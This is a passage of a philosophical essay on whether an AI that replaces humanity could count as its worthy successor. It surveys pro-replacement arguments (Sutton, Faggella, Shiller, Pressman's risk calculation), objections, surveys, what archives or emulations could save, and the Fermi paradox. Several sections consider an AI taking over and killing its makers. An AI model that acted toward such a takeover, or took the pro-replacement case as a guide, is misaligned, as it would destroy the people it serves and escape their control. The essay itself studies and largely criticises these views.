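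The scheme could fail if the simulated people realized that someone was watching and hid their intentions. One critic thought that predicting their behavior might be as hard as aligning an AI. Another reader pointed out that we would hand over the universe only if we expected the new owners to do something we approved of, so they would be aligned with us in the sense that matters. Christiano's civilization would be a good successor because people had examined and chosen it, so the example gives little comfort about an AI that takes over against its makers' wishes.

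### Whether it would be an heir

Moravec thought that intelligent machines would carry on the larger part of our heredity, which is cultural. Today's language models fit this idea better than anything he could have examined in 1988, because they learn from a large part of what people have written. But learning from people doesn't make a machine their heir, since spies also study the people they hope to defeat.

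Keeping human records would be even weaker evidence that an AI is humanity's heir. The museums of several empires hold fine collections from peoples those empires destroyed, but few people would call the empires heirs to those peoples. Likewise, an AI that preserved every book because it hoped to sell them to aliens would be a dealer in human goods rather than an heir.

An AI would have a better claim to be humanity's heir if it continued what people had begun, for example by carrying on our mathematics because it wanted to know the answers, writing new songs in human traditions, or telling its own successors where these things came from. John David Pressman, a programmer who writes about language models, repeats a saying that anything that wants him to consider it a descendant had better consider him its ancestor. This requires an AI to honour the people who shaped it, and training could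 shape an AI without making it honour them.

Human descendants' values would also drift from ours. Pressman observes that people from the year 1500 would find our society and many of our opinions strange and offensive. We still count as their heirs, so demanding that an AI share all our values would hold it to a stricter standard than the one we meet.

One of Christiano's readers suggested a test that allows for this. The test asks whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about you were different, rather than whether you want it now. Someone who dislikes opera can imagine loving it after a different childhood, but it is much harder to imagine wanting nothing except paperclips and still being recognizably yourself. The reader admitted that he had no good way to say which facts are essential, and most of the disagreement about successors could return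 as disagreement over that question.

Continuity might matter to the living as much as to the dead. The philosopher John Danaher argues that part of the meaning of our lives depends on others carrying on after us, and that artificial offspring could fill this role, perhaps better than biological ones. His example is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds a daughter. But Data built his daughter because he wanted one, and an AI that killed its makers would be a very different kind of offspring.

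### Those who would welcome replacement

Another reason Moravec accepted replacement was that he expected competition to push all minds, human or machine, towards whatever form works best, so the human form would not last long in any case. Pressman doubts this, and thinks a planner who started with human values would steer the future somewhere different from one who started with other values.

Richard Sutton argues that people should prepare for AI succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority decides how the world should run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks we can choose whether to regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of them.

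The first three steps are plausible, but people working on alignment and regulation hope to prove the fourth wrong. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen. This wouldn't make it right to hasten succession, just as the fact that everyone alive today will die doesn't make it right to kill any of them early.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, sets a higher standard. He would give the future to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it in control instead of humanity. The traits he looks for include consciousness and an ability to keep opening up new possibilities. He doesn't trust the current race between companies to produce one, and wants governments to coordinate so that the first superintelligence isn't worthless.

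According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024), the wish for replacement extends beyond a few writers. In it, Torres describes a group in Silicon Valley who either don't mind human extinction or hope to bring it about within decades, as long as "posthuman" beings take our place. Torres names Google co-founder Larry Page as a member.

The most careful argument for replacement, which a hostile AI could not use, comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller. His 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds every morally important trait of natural ones, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice,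 which evolution gave us because it selected for survival, not happiness.

He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we ought to make a relatively small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if it changes which beings come to exist. His main support is a case in which we heat the planet for our own profit. Doing so would also change who meets and has children, so many of the people who suffer later would owe their existence to our decision. Most people still think we would be acting wrongly. Shiller argues that if we have reason to avoid a worse future for whoever exists, we have a similar reason to choose a better one. He adds that land, energy and materials are limited and that artificial beings could use them to live better lives than ours, and concludes that the decent thing to do is to make our children artificial.

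He answers three objections:

- Some people think imperfections give life depth. Designers could then include the most valuable ones, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if people already had the ideal amount of misery.
- Medicine might improve people instead. Starting afresh would probably be easier, and people would still need farmland and houses.
- Humanity adds to the diversity of the world. Artificial beings could be more diverse than we are, and a small number of humans could stay on in their own communities.

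Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer biological children in each generation, and the last people would have artificial descendants for company. He says readers who can't accept the conclusion should look for a false assumption, and he considers it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever recognize artificial consciousness.

The argument assumes that people will get to choose their successors' traits, and this is the assumption that matters most for a takeover. A misaligned AI is by definition one whose makers failed to give it the traits they wanted. The Future Beneficence Principle also applies only when the present generation would lose comparatively little, and an AI that killed everyone would inflict the greatest possible loss on that generation. A person could therefore accept the whole argument and still regard extinction by such an AI as a crime and a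 disaster.

### Those who would refuse it

Some opponents reject even a peaceful replacement. In a 2024 article on human extinction and AI, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça hold that we should preserve humanity because humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They also consider what artificial descendants might be like and whether it would be ethical to create them. On their account, a robot that stored human culture perfectly could not hand down human value unless it was also sentient, conscious and rational.

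Their account also leaves open the possibility that robots could replace us. If sentience, consciousness and reason give us value, a robot with all three would seem to have as much. Torres objects to this whole line of thought and calls it "digital eugenics", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark.

A more stubborn opponent thinks that humanity matters to us because it is ours. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude, correctly by their own standards, that the universe would be better without us. He thought "Whose side are you on?" would then be a good question. G. A. Cohen argued similarly that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Parents who wouldn't exchange their child for a cleverer one aren't mistaken about the child's value.

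Shiller thinks attachments of this kind lead to bias, as they do with race and sex. Barnett agrees, and says that preferring our species as such dismisses an AI civilization without considering whether it would be valuable. He adds that someone who cared most about preserving the species might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and billions of people would die in the meantime. He thinks human extinction by AI would be terrible mainly because it would kill everyone alive, but not far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

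Refusing to count an AI's suffering because it is made of silicon would be a prejudice, but refusing to let AI replace humanity is different. A family can recognize that strangers matter as much as they do and still refuse to give up their house to them. Barnett's comparison with old age also ignores that the AI would be killing people, and that people who die of old age usually leave children and friends behind.

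### Two buttons

Some people would accept a risk of replacement without hoping for it. Pressman's case for doing so has explicit numbers.

Pressman asks the reader to choose between two buttons. The first pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 percent of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The second continues AI development, with a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and then settles the universe, creating a future 70 percent as valuable as the one we would have made. He would press the second. He means the 10 percent as an unavoidable risk, and says that bringing about this outcome deliberately would be an atrocity.

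Let a future in which humanity flourishes in space be worth 1. The survivors of the nuclear war would live on Earth at the population of about 1600. Even if they lasted a million years, they would live fewer than 10^15 years of life between them, compared with at least 10^34 in the settled universe, so their future is worth almost 0 on this scale. The expected values are

first button: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

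second button: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97.

With these numbers, the second button scores higher even without the 70 percent. If the successors' future were worth nothing, it would still score 0.90, since its risk is 10 percent and the first button's is 15. Pressman says he would press the first button if the AI were a paperclip maker, but the calculation supports that choice only if a universe of paperclips is much worse than an empty one.

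The 70 percent becomes decisive when the risk from AI is higher. If *p* is the chance that AI kills everyone and *s* is the value of its future, the second button has the higher expected value when

*p* × (1 − *s*) < 0.15.

| Value of the AI's future | Score of second button at 10 percent risk | Score at 30 percent risk | Highest risk at which it beats the first button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 50 percent |
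| 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 20 percent |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 15 percent |

Assuming that the successors are valuable therefore raises the acceptable risk of killing everyone from 15 percent to 50 percent.

The middle row comes from Pressman's own doubts. He estimates the chances that AI successors would have various traits he considers important:

| Trait | Chance |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80 percent |
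| There are separate minds that could care about one another | 90 percent |
| They do care about one another, if they want to have fun | 99 percent |
| They get bored | 90 percent |
| They don't just tamper with their own rewards | 80 percent |
| They go on learning | 90 percent |

Multiplying these gives about 46 percent, which he lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. With a one-third chance of a future worth 0.7 and a two-thirds chance of one worth nothing, the expected value is about 0.23.

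Pressman also multiplies the chances that each of the six traits will be missing, and gets about 1 in 2.5 million for a future in which nothing of value remains. This assumes that the traits are independent and that all six must be missing for all value to be lost. Yudkowsky argues that losing one can be enough. Pressman's estimate for consciousness leaves a 20 percent chance of a universe without conscious beings.

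The calculation also leaves out the people who would die. In a world of 8 billion, the first button kills 1.14 billion on average (15 percent of 95 percent) and the second 800 million, so counting deaths favours Pressman's choice with these figures. But if the risk from AI were 40 percent, the second button would still score higher, 0.88 against 0.85, while killing 3.2 billion people on average. Choosing by score would then mean accepting about 2 billion more deaths to gain 0.03 on this scale.

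A company that builds a dangerous AI wrongs everyone by exposing them to a risk they haven't agreed to, and counting deaths doesn't capture that wrong either. The company can't excuse itself by saying that someone else might have started a war. Valuing the successors' future at 0.7 doesn't compensate the victims.

Some of the other assumptions are doubtful too. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that civilization would probably recover even if a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, though a shortage of easily reached coal would make recovery harder. If the chance of recovery were 80 percent and a recovered civilization went on to do as well as ours, the first button would also score 0.97. A pause might also make AI safer, and going ahead with AI wouldn't remove the danger of nuclear war.

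### What surveys have asked

Researchers have mostly surveyed people on whether AI will cause human extinction, and seldom on whether a worthy successor would make that acceptable. The best-known survey of experts, conducted in 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers and included several questions about extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. When organizers put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5 percent, though people who attend such events are likely to be more worried than most.

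These numbers don't measure how the respondents felt about replacement. Sutton and Torres could both answer "20 percent", even though the prospect would make Sutton proud and horrify Torres. Respondents to the 2023 survey also rated how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, but the survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a researcher who would welcome worthy successors had no natural way to say so.

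The closest evidence on public attitudes comes from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a total of 3,500 responses from three rounds of a survey of American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 47.9 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2 percent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. These add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have agreed with both, which suggests that many had no settled view.

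Among respondents, 67.9 percent agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and 50.4 percent agreed that in that case we must respect its personhood. But 69 percent supported a ban on creating sentient AI, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. This suggests that most Americans would treat a sentient AI decently if one existed but would prefer that nobody made one. To find out whether they object to replacement itself, a survey would have to hold the number of human deaths constant across several futures, including at zero, and vary only what came afterwards.

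## What human extinction would destroy, and what a surviving record would save

A survey that held deaths constant would separate what Émile Torres calls Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process in which people die out. Being Extinct is the lasting condition afterwards, in which there are no people. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by what they think of the condition that follows:

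- Equivalence theorists think it adds nothing. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about.
- Further-loss theorists think it is bad as well, because of everything the world would then lack.
- Pro-extinctionists think it would be better than humanity carrying on, usually because nobody would suffer any more or because people would stop damaging nature.

Suppose an AI uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species fades out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, since nobody would die early or against their will. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome the result, though he condemns extinction by killing. But the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".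 Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 percent of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying.

Torres is roughly an equivalence theorist, but thinks dying out could be worse than any other catastrophe of similar size, because nobody could take comfort in the thought that the world would go on. A library on the Moon might console some of the last people while they were alive. After they died, it could not reduce the harm that equivalence theorists care about, unless storing people's minds counts as saving their lives. Pro-extinctionists could ignore an unread library, but emulations might bring back the suffering they wanted to end. The value of a record therefore depends mostly on the further losses, some of which it could make up for much better than others.

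### Future lives

Utilitarians emphasize the loss of the people who would never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years, some 500 trillion more people would be born. That is more than 60,000 for each person alive today.

An archive holds none of these lives, even if it contains every book ever written about childhood and an AI understands them all. It could make such lives possible only if an AI used its genetic data to start humanity again. Emulated people might do better, since they could go on living and perhaps create new emulated people. That would require the AI to give them enough computing power, and it assumes that emulations are conscious.

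Some philosophers don't count people who will never be born as a loss. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) describes what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Anyone who accepts this must find another reason to regret extinction or side with the equivalence theorists.

### Art, singing and friendship

In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), Lionel Verney, the only survivor of a plague, lists what has disappeared with humanity, including poetry, philosophy, sculpture, music, theatre and laughter. An archive could save some of these completely and others only in part. An exact copy of a poem's words is the poem. A scan of a statue records its shape but not the marble, and a recording of laughter leaves out what people were laughing at.

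Whether an unread poem is worth anything is a harder question. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. If he was right, an unopened archive might save much of the value of human art. But Knutzen imagines people across a continent passing a light from hand to hand, forming a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and the people gain nothing from taking part. He thinks the exercise would be pointless. If so, an unopened archive preserves only the chance of something valuable, which depends on a reader. An AI that understood the poems would be a reader of sorts, at least if it was conscious.

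Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers regard humanity as worth conserving. A record can't conserve humanity, just as museum skins don't conserve the thylacine, a marsupial that died out in the twentieth century.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last. But many things people value are activities, which last only while somebody takes part. His examples in a later book, which Greaves quotes in her review, include beautiful singing, intimate friendship, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes.

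A recording of a village choir preserves how the choir sounded one evening. An AI that understood the music could also compose new pieces in the same style and perform them perfectly. Someone who valued neighbours meeting to sing together, even badly, would still think almost everything was missing, though someone who cared only about the sound might not miss anything.

Friendship is a clearer case, because an AI can't carry on someone else's friendship at all. Suppose two women write to each other every week for forty years, and an AI keeps all the letters. It can explain every private joke, and could write the next letter so well that neither woman would have spotted the forgery. But once both women are dead, neither is there to care about the other, so the friendship is over. The AI might form valuable friendships with other AIs, but those would be different friendships. If it emulated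 both women, they might resume theirs, but if it emulated only one, she would be bereaved.

Greaves thinks Scheffler mainly describes what people already care about and doesn't explain why they should. She says that asking why we should want singing to continue after our deaths is not very different from asking why we should care about future generations. Her answer is that singing and friendship would make future people's lives good. If she is right, losing them is part of losing those lives and not a separate loss.

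Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most people would be dismayed that particular people, places and ways of life would disappear, and that few would start by weighing the end of all joy against the end of all misery. That reaction is good evidence of how people value things, though it doesn't show that they are right to value them that way. Still, it is hard to see how someone who valued a friend only as a source of general well-being could be much of a friend.

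### Unfinished projects

Scheffler also asks which activities would still seem worth doing before the asteroid came. Cancer research would seem much less worthwhile, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in helping patients over many years. Scientists happily work on cures they don't expect to live to see, so their own deaths don't make the work pointless in the way that everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

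An archive would save the notes from research into a cure, and an AI could use them to complete the work, but there would be no people left to treat. A historian who wrote to be read might come closer to achieving her purpose, if an AI counted as the kind of reader she had in mind.

Other projects aim at knowledge for its own sake. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes long, unfinished endeavours. Knutzen develops this into a separate account of why extinction would be bad. People can get closer to the goal of science, which is the systematic understanding of nature. Art has no such goal, so it makes sense to want it to continue but not to be finished. Knutzen calls the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal progress-value and the value of continuing something perpetuation-value. He thinks progress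 in science would make humanity's history more meaningful even if it made nobody happier.

An AI could plausibly complete physics, especially if it began with all the data from our telescopes and particle colliders, but it is less obvious that this would finish the work humanity began. Knutzen compares science to a relay race over several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. An AI that took over our half-finished experiments to learn the answers would somewhat resemble the last runner. But it would also have killed the people whose work it took over, and Knutzen describes the hope for further progress as a hope that future human beings will continue the work.

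If an AI used the human record to complete physics, Newton and the many forgotten people who ground lenses would at least have helped to produce the final theory. They would have contributed nothing if the AI discovered all of physics from its own experiments, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself. If the archive survived unread, human physics would remain where it stopped. Emulated physicists could resume the work themselves.

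Masny argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that Knutzen's account is too narrow. Masny starts from Susan Wolf's view that a life gets meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects that the person cares about. If a species gets meaning in the same way, then art counts as much as science, and so do moral projects such as keeping slavery abolished, which take constant effort. None of these ever runs out. There will still be more to do in architecture after builders finish the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church under construction since 1882.

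Knutzen accepts that his reason for avoiding extinction would disappear if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile goals. An AI that completed physics while people were still alive would therefore remove one of his reasons for human survival. On Masny's account, people would still have plenty to do, and it would be harder for an AI to finish things on our behalf. If it solved physics only to build better paperclip factories, it would have the right equations without having cared about understanding nature.

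Moral goals, such as ending hunger, are different again. Extinction would not achieve that goal, even though nobody would be left to go hungry. Knutzen thinks such goals are about how people should live if the human story continues, and are not reasons to continue it.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone agreed to let humanity die out, this would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity. During the siege of Leningrad in the 1940s, several botanists starved to death while guarding a seed collection they could have eaten. An AI might keep the seeds' genomes and the botanists' names for ever, but the botanists saved the seeds so that people could grow food. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned whether sacrifices like theirs give us a duty to prevent extinction, and Knutzen is sceptical too. It would be odd if a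 debt to people like the botanists obliged a generation to have children it didn't want. But an AI that killed everyone would destroy what the botanists died for, whether or not we owed them anything.

### The memory of the dead

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that extinction would also take something from the dead. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he argued that if today's people die, past people die with them, because "where there is no one who remembers, there will be nothing left to remember". The past would then be as though it had never happened, which Anders called a second death.

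If everyone died tomorrow, it would still be true that Cleopatra had ruled Egypt, but there might be nobody left to remember her. Most people who ever lived have already been forgotten, even their names, so extinction would mainly end the remembrance of the famous and the recently dead.

An unread archive wouldn't prevent the loss Anders describes, since that would take someone who remembers. But somebody might later read it and find out about us. An AI that understood the archive would know that Cleopatra had lived, and might know more about her than any historian does. Whether this is enough depends on what people want when they hope to be remembered. Scheffler observes that many people seem to feel that being "gone" consists in nobody remembering them. He thinks that leaving friends behind makes the future seem less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party we had to leave early.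 An AI that held everyone's files would know a lot about us, but it would still be a stranger. Emulated people would come closest to what most of us have in mind, because an emulated daughter could go on missing her father.

The table shows the most that each kind of record could save. The last column assumes that the emulations are conscious and that the AI lets them live together in reasonable conditions.

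| What extinction would end | Unread archive | Archive that an AI understands | Emulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives | None | None, unless the AI restarts humanity | Some |
| Existing art and science | The works that can be copied | The works and a reader | The works and people who love them |
| Singing, friendship and other practices | Descriptions and recordings | Imitations of some, but no human friendships | Most |
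| Unfinished projects | Notes | Perhaps science | Most, if they have the means |
| Memory of the dead | Facts that nobody recalls | Knowledge, perhaps without caring | People who remember and care |

### Whether forgetting the dead harms them

Anders's fear makes most sense if it is possible to harm the dead. The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the classic argument that it isn't. On a common reading, he thought nothing can harm you unless you suffer from it. Dead people no longer exist, so they can't suffer, and nothing can harm them. If he was right, an AI that deleted every trace of humanity would not harm the people it had already killed.

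The argument also implies that death doesn't harm the person who dies. A painless extinction that nobody saw coming would then harm nobody, which is very hard to believe. The main modern answer is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had, even if they never notice the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls this view deprivationist.

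Deprivation explains why killing someone harms them, but not why forgetting them would, because being forgotten doesn't deprive a dead person of any further life. Philosophers who argue that forgetting is a harm usually appeal to interests that outlast a life. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, imagines spending his life on a philosophical masterpiece that somebody destroys soon after his death, before anyone has read it. It seems reasonable to say that this would be bad for him, because he wanted people to read the book and that wish shaped his whole life.

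Critics answer that there is nobody left for the harm to happen to. Pitcher and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that the victim is the living person, whose hopes were going to fail all along. Pitcher thought this was no stranger than other facts about the future, because it doesn't require later events to change the past. Writing in the 1980s, he pointed out that if the world blew up during the next presidency, it would already be true of Ronald Reagan that he was the second-last American president.

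Some philosophers still deny that a person can be harmed after death, because they think a harm must cause a real change in someone's body or mind. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people, when asked, say that nothing can harm you after you are dead. Christopher Fruge takes the opposite extreme and argues that a person can have well-being even after death.

The reply that people's interests can outlast their deaths is persuasive, but it applies to fewer people than Anders would have wanted, because forgetting harms only those who wanted to be remembered. Even for them, a record may not be enough. An archive that nobody opens would satisfy an author who only wanted the manuscript to survive, but not one who wanted readers. Keeping everything could also harm people who, like Franz Kafka, wanted their private papers burned.

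### Whether a copied person has survived

A person who wants to go on living would need more from a record than one who only wants to be remembered. Whether a scanned person would survive as an emulation, in an alien zoo or anywhere else, depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection* uses Parfit's distinction between qualitative and numerical identity. Two new copies of the same novel are qualitatively identical because they match in every detail, but they are numerically two books. A perfect emulation would be qualitatively identical to you when it started running, but people dispute whether it would also be you.

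People who think that a person is a pattern of memories and character believe that a close enough copy would be the same person. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that the copy could lose as much as people forget overnight, since we still regard someone who wakes up as the same person. They guess that the information needed is somewhere between a gigabyte and a million gigabytes. On this view, people are not fully dead until the information that made them who they were is beyond recovery. If an AI killed someone and deleted the last scan of them years later, their death would be complete only after the deletion.

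Others think an emulation would not be the original person. If a person is a living human animal, as some philosophers think, the person died when the animal did, and the emulation is a very good likeness. If a person is a continuous stream of consciousness, the person ended when the stream stopped. Turchin and Chernyakov object that comas and anaesthetics also interrupt consciousness, yet nobody thinks a patient becomes a different person during surgery. But the patient has the same living brain before and after the operation, and an emulation has no such link with the original. People who believe in souls would have to know where the soul had gone, which nobody can measure.

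Copying makes the pattern view harder to accept. If the AI runs two emulations of you, both remember your wedding, but they are two people, so they can't both be numerically identical to you. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, not numerical identity, and two people could have those connections. If he is right, whether the emulation is "really" you matters much less than whether it carries on your memories, plans and affections.

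These answers also affect Torres's first group. If people survive as emulations, an AI that scanned and ran everyone might have killed far fewer people than it seemed to, though *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct. A scan that nobody ever ran would be something like a patient who never wakes from anaesthesia.

### People rebuilt from traces

Most people in history died without a scan, but Turchin proposes in *You Only Live Twice* that a future AI could rebuild them from whatever evidence is left, including DNA, photographs, letters and other people's memories. For a person with plenty of data, the AI could adjust a general model of a human mind until it behaved like that person, though Turchin admits that this might produce little more than an advanced chatbot. The AI could also simulate the person's whole life, starting from their DNA and early surroundings and correcting the simulation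 whenever it departed from the known facts.

He thinks simulating all of human history at once would be more efficient, because one piece of evidence can then help rebuild many people. For example, evidence that a town had a tower would help rebuild everyone who lived there, since they all knew about it. The simulation would leave out moments of unbearable suffering, and each person who died in it would wake up in an afterlife suited to what they had expected.

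The main obstacle is information that no longer exists. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his dead friend John Smith back but remembers only that the surname began with S. Even if getting the name right were all that mattered, and Bob also knew that the surname had five letters, there would be 26^4, or about 457,000, possibilities. Bob might be satisfied with any John S., but John would want to be John Smith.

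Turchin suggests filling the gaps at random and relying on parallel universes, if they exist, to produce all the other versions, so that the right John exists somewhere. This wouldn't help Bob much, because he would almost certainly meet somebody else. More intelligence wouldn't solve the problem either, because if two different childhoods would have left exactly the same traces, an AI couldn't work out from them which one happened.

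On the pattern view, then, a person rebuilt from a good scan has a serious claim to have survived. A medieval farmer rebuilt from a scrap of DNA and a tax roll has almost no such claim. He might be conscious, but he would be closer to a character in a well-researched historical novel.

### Consent and treatment

The treatment of emulations matters whichever view of identity is right. If the emulation in the alien zoo is you, the aliens have imprisoned you. Otherwise, they have created and imprisoned a new person who remembers your family as her own and grieves for them. The aliens would be wronging someone unless emulations had no experiences.

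Consent is more complicated. Turchin worries about people being revived against their will, and about a hostile AI reviving them to torture them. Someone might agree to a scan in the hope of waking up among friends, without agreeing to being exhibited or experimented on. If the emulation is a different person, then whoever agreed to the scan consented on someone else's behalf. The safest rule would be to ask people before scanning them and then ask whoever wakes up whether they want to go on living, but an AI that had killed everyone would be unlikely to follow it.

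### Brain preservation as a safeguard

In 2026 an advocate of brain preservation argued that storing people's brains could make an AI catastrophe less likely. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, each year of delay might mean more than 60 million deaths, which gives AI companies a powerful argument for going fast.

Bostrom put numbers on this argument in February 2026, without recommending the policy it seems to support. Suppose you have 40 years left, and an aligned superintelligence would give you a life expectancy of about 1,400 years by keeping your risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old. If *p* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now raises your expected lifespan when

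(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent. The model compares building it now with never having it, and leaves out everyone who hasn't been born.

Brain preservation changes the comparison by making ordinary death less final. Technicians would use chemicals and cold to preserve a dying person's brain before it decayed, in the hope that later medicine could revive the person. In surveys by the advocate and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 percent chance that such a patient could ever be revived. If someone who waited had a 25 percent chance of being revived to live the same 1,400 years, waiting would be worth 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years. The highest risk worth taking would then fall from 97 percent to about 72 percent.

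That is still an enormous risk. Even so, a cheap and reliable way to preserve brains would weaken the claim that people must hurry because the dying can't wait. It would protect people much less if an AI killed everyone. The preserved brains would then be one more record, kept in tanks that somebody has to maintain, and the patients would depend on the AI to wake them.

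## Whether anyone else is thinking in the universe, and how that changes the value of human survival

Human extinction would end human science and human friendship whatever else exists. How much the universe would lose depends on whether there are other civilizations. If they are common, some could settle the galaxies that people would have settled. If there are none, and no conscious AI remains, there might be nothing left anywhere that could do mathematics or tell right from wrong.

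Nobody has found evidence of another civilization. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions where everybody was, and his question became known as the Fermi paradox. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of its age, so any aliens would have had plenty of time to get here.

### Multiplying guesses

The usual way to estimate how many civilizations we could detect in our galaxy is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961:

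civilizations = stars formed per year × share with planets × habitable planets per system × share of those with life × share of those with intelligence × share of those we could detect × years they stay detectable

People commonly use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used an invented example to show why this misleads. In it, the chance of a civilization arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilizations, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10^−44. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty about 21 percent of the time. This happens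 because a few low draws greatly reduce the product. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 0.1.

Our actual uncertainty is much wider than this, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors think the rate at which it begins could plausibly vary over 200 powers of ten. They modelled this rate with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The mean number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. A minority of draws with enormous numbers pulls up the mean, so we can expect millions of civilizations on average and still think we are probably alone.

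They then adjusted the result for what astronomers have failed to see:

| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53 percent | 39 percent |
| No galaxy where a civilization uses most of the starlight | 66 percent | 54 percent |
| No settlers in our part of the galaxy | 99.6 percent | 85 percent |

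The figure in the last row is high because it depends on assuming that settlers could cross the galaxy and that we would recognize their signs. The figures closer to the top of the table are more suitable for anyone who doubts either assumption.

The range of 50 powers of ten is a judgement, and chemists might narrow it a great deal if they learned how life began. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor from other researchers' published guesses, the chance of being alone, before any adjustment, fell to 30 percent for the galaxy and 10 percent for the observable universe. Both figures are still far too high for the lack of any sign of aliens to count as a paradox.

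### Whether intelligence needs a run of luck

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from two numbers that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's total lifetime is about 10 billion years. These figures are oddly close, since the Sun's fuel supply shouldn't affect how fast animals evolve. If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do mostly produce it late, as ours did.

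Carter concluded that evolution must have passed through at least one hard step, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines as a step that was unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans, each of which seems to have arisen only once on Earth.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give other reasons why an evolutionary innovation might appear to have happened only once. The first species to make it may fill all the available space, so that later ones can't get started. The innovation may also destroy the conditions it arose in. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and the oxygen that later organisms released may have prevented life from starting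 again. Or the innovation may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace.

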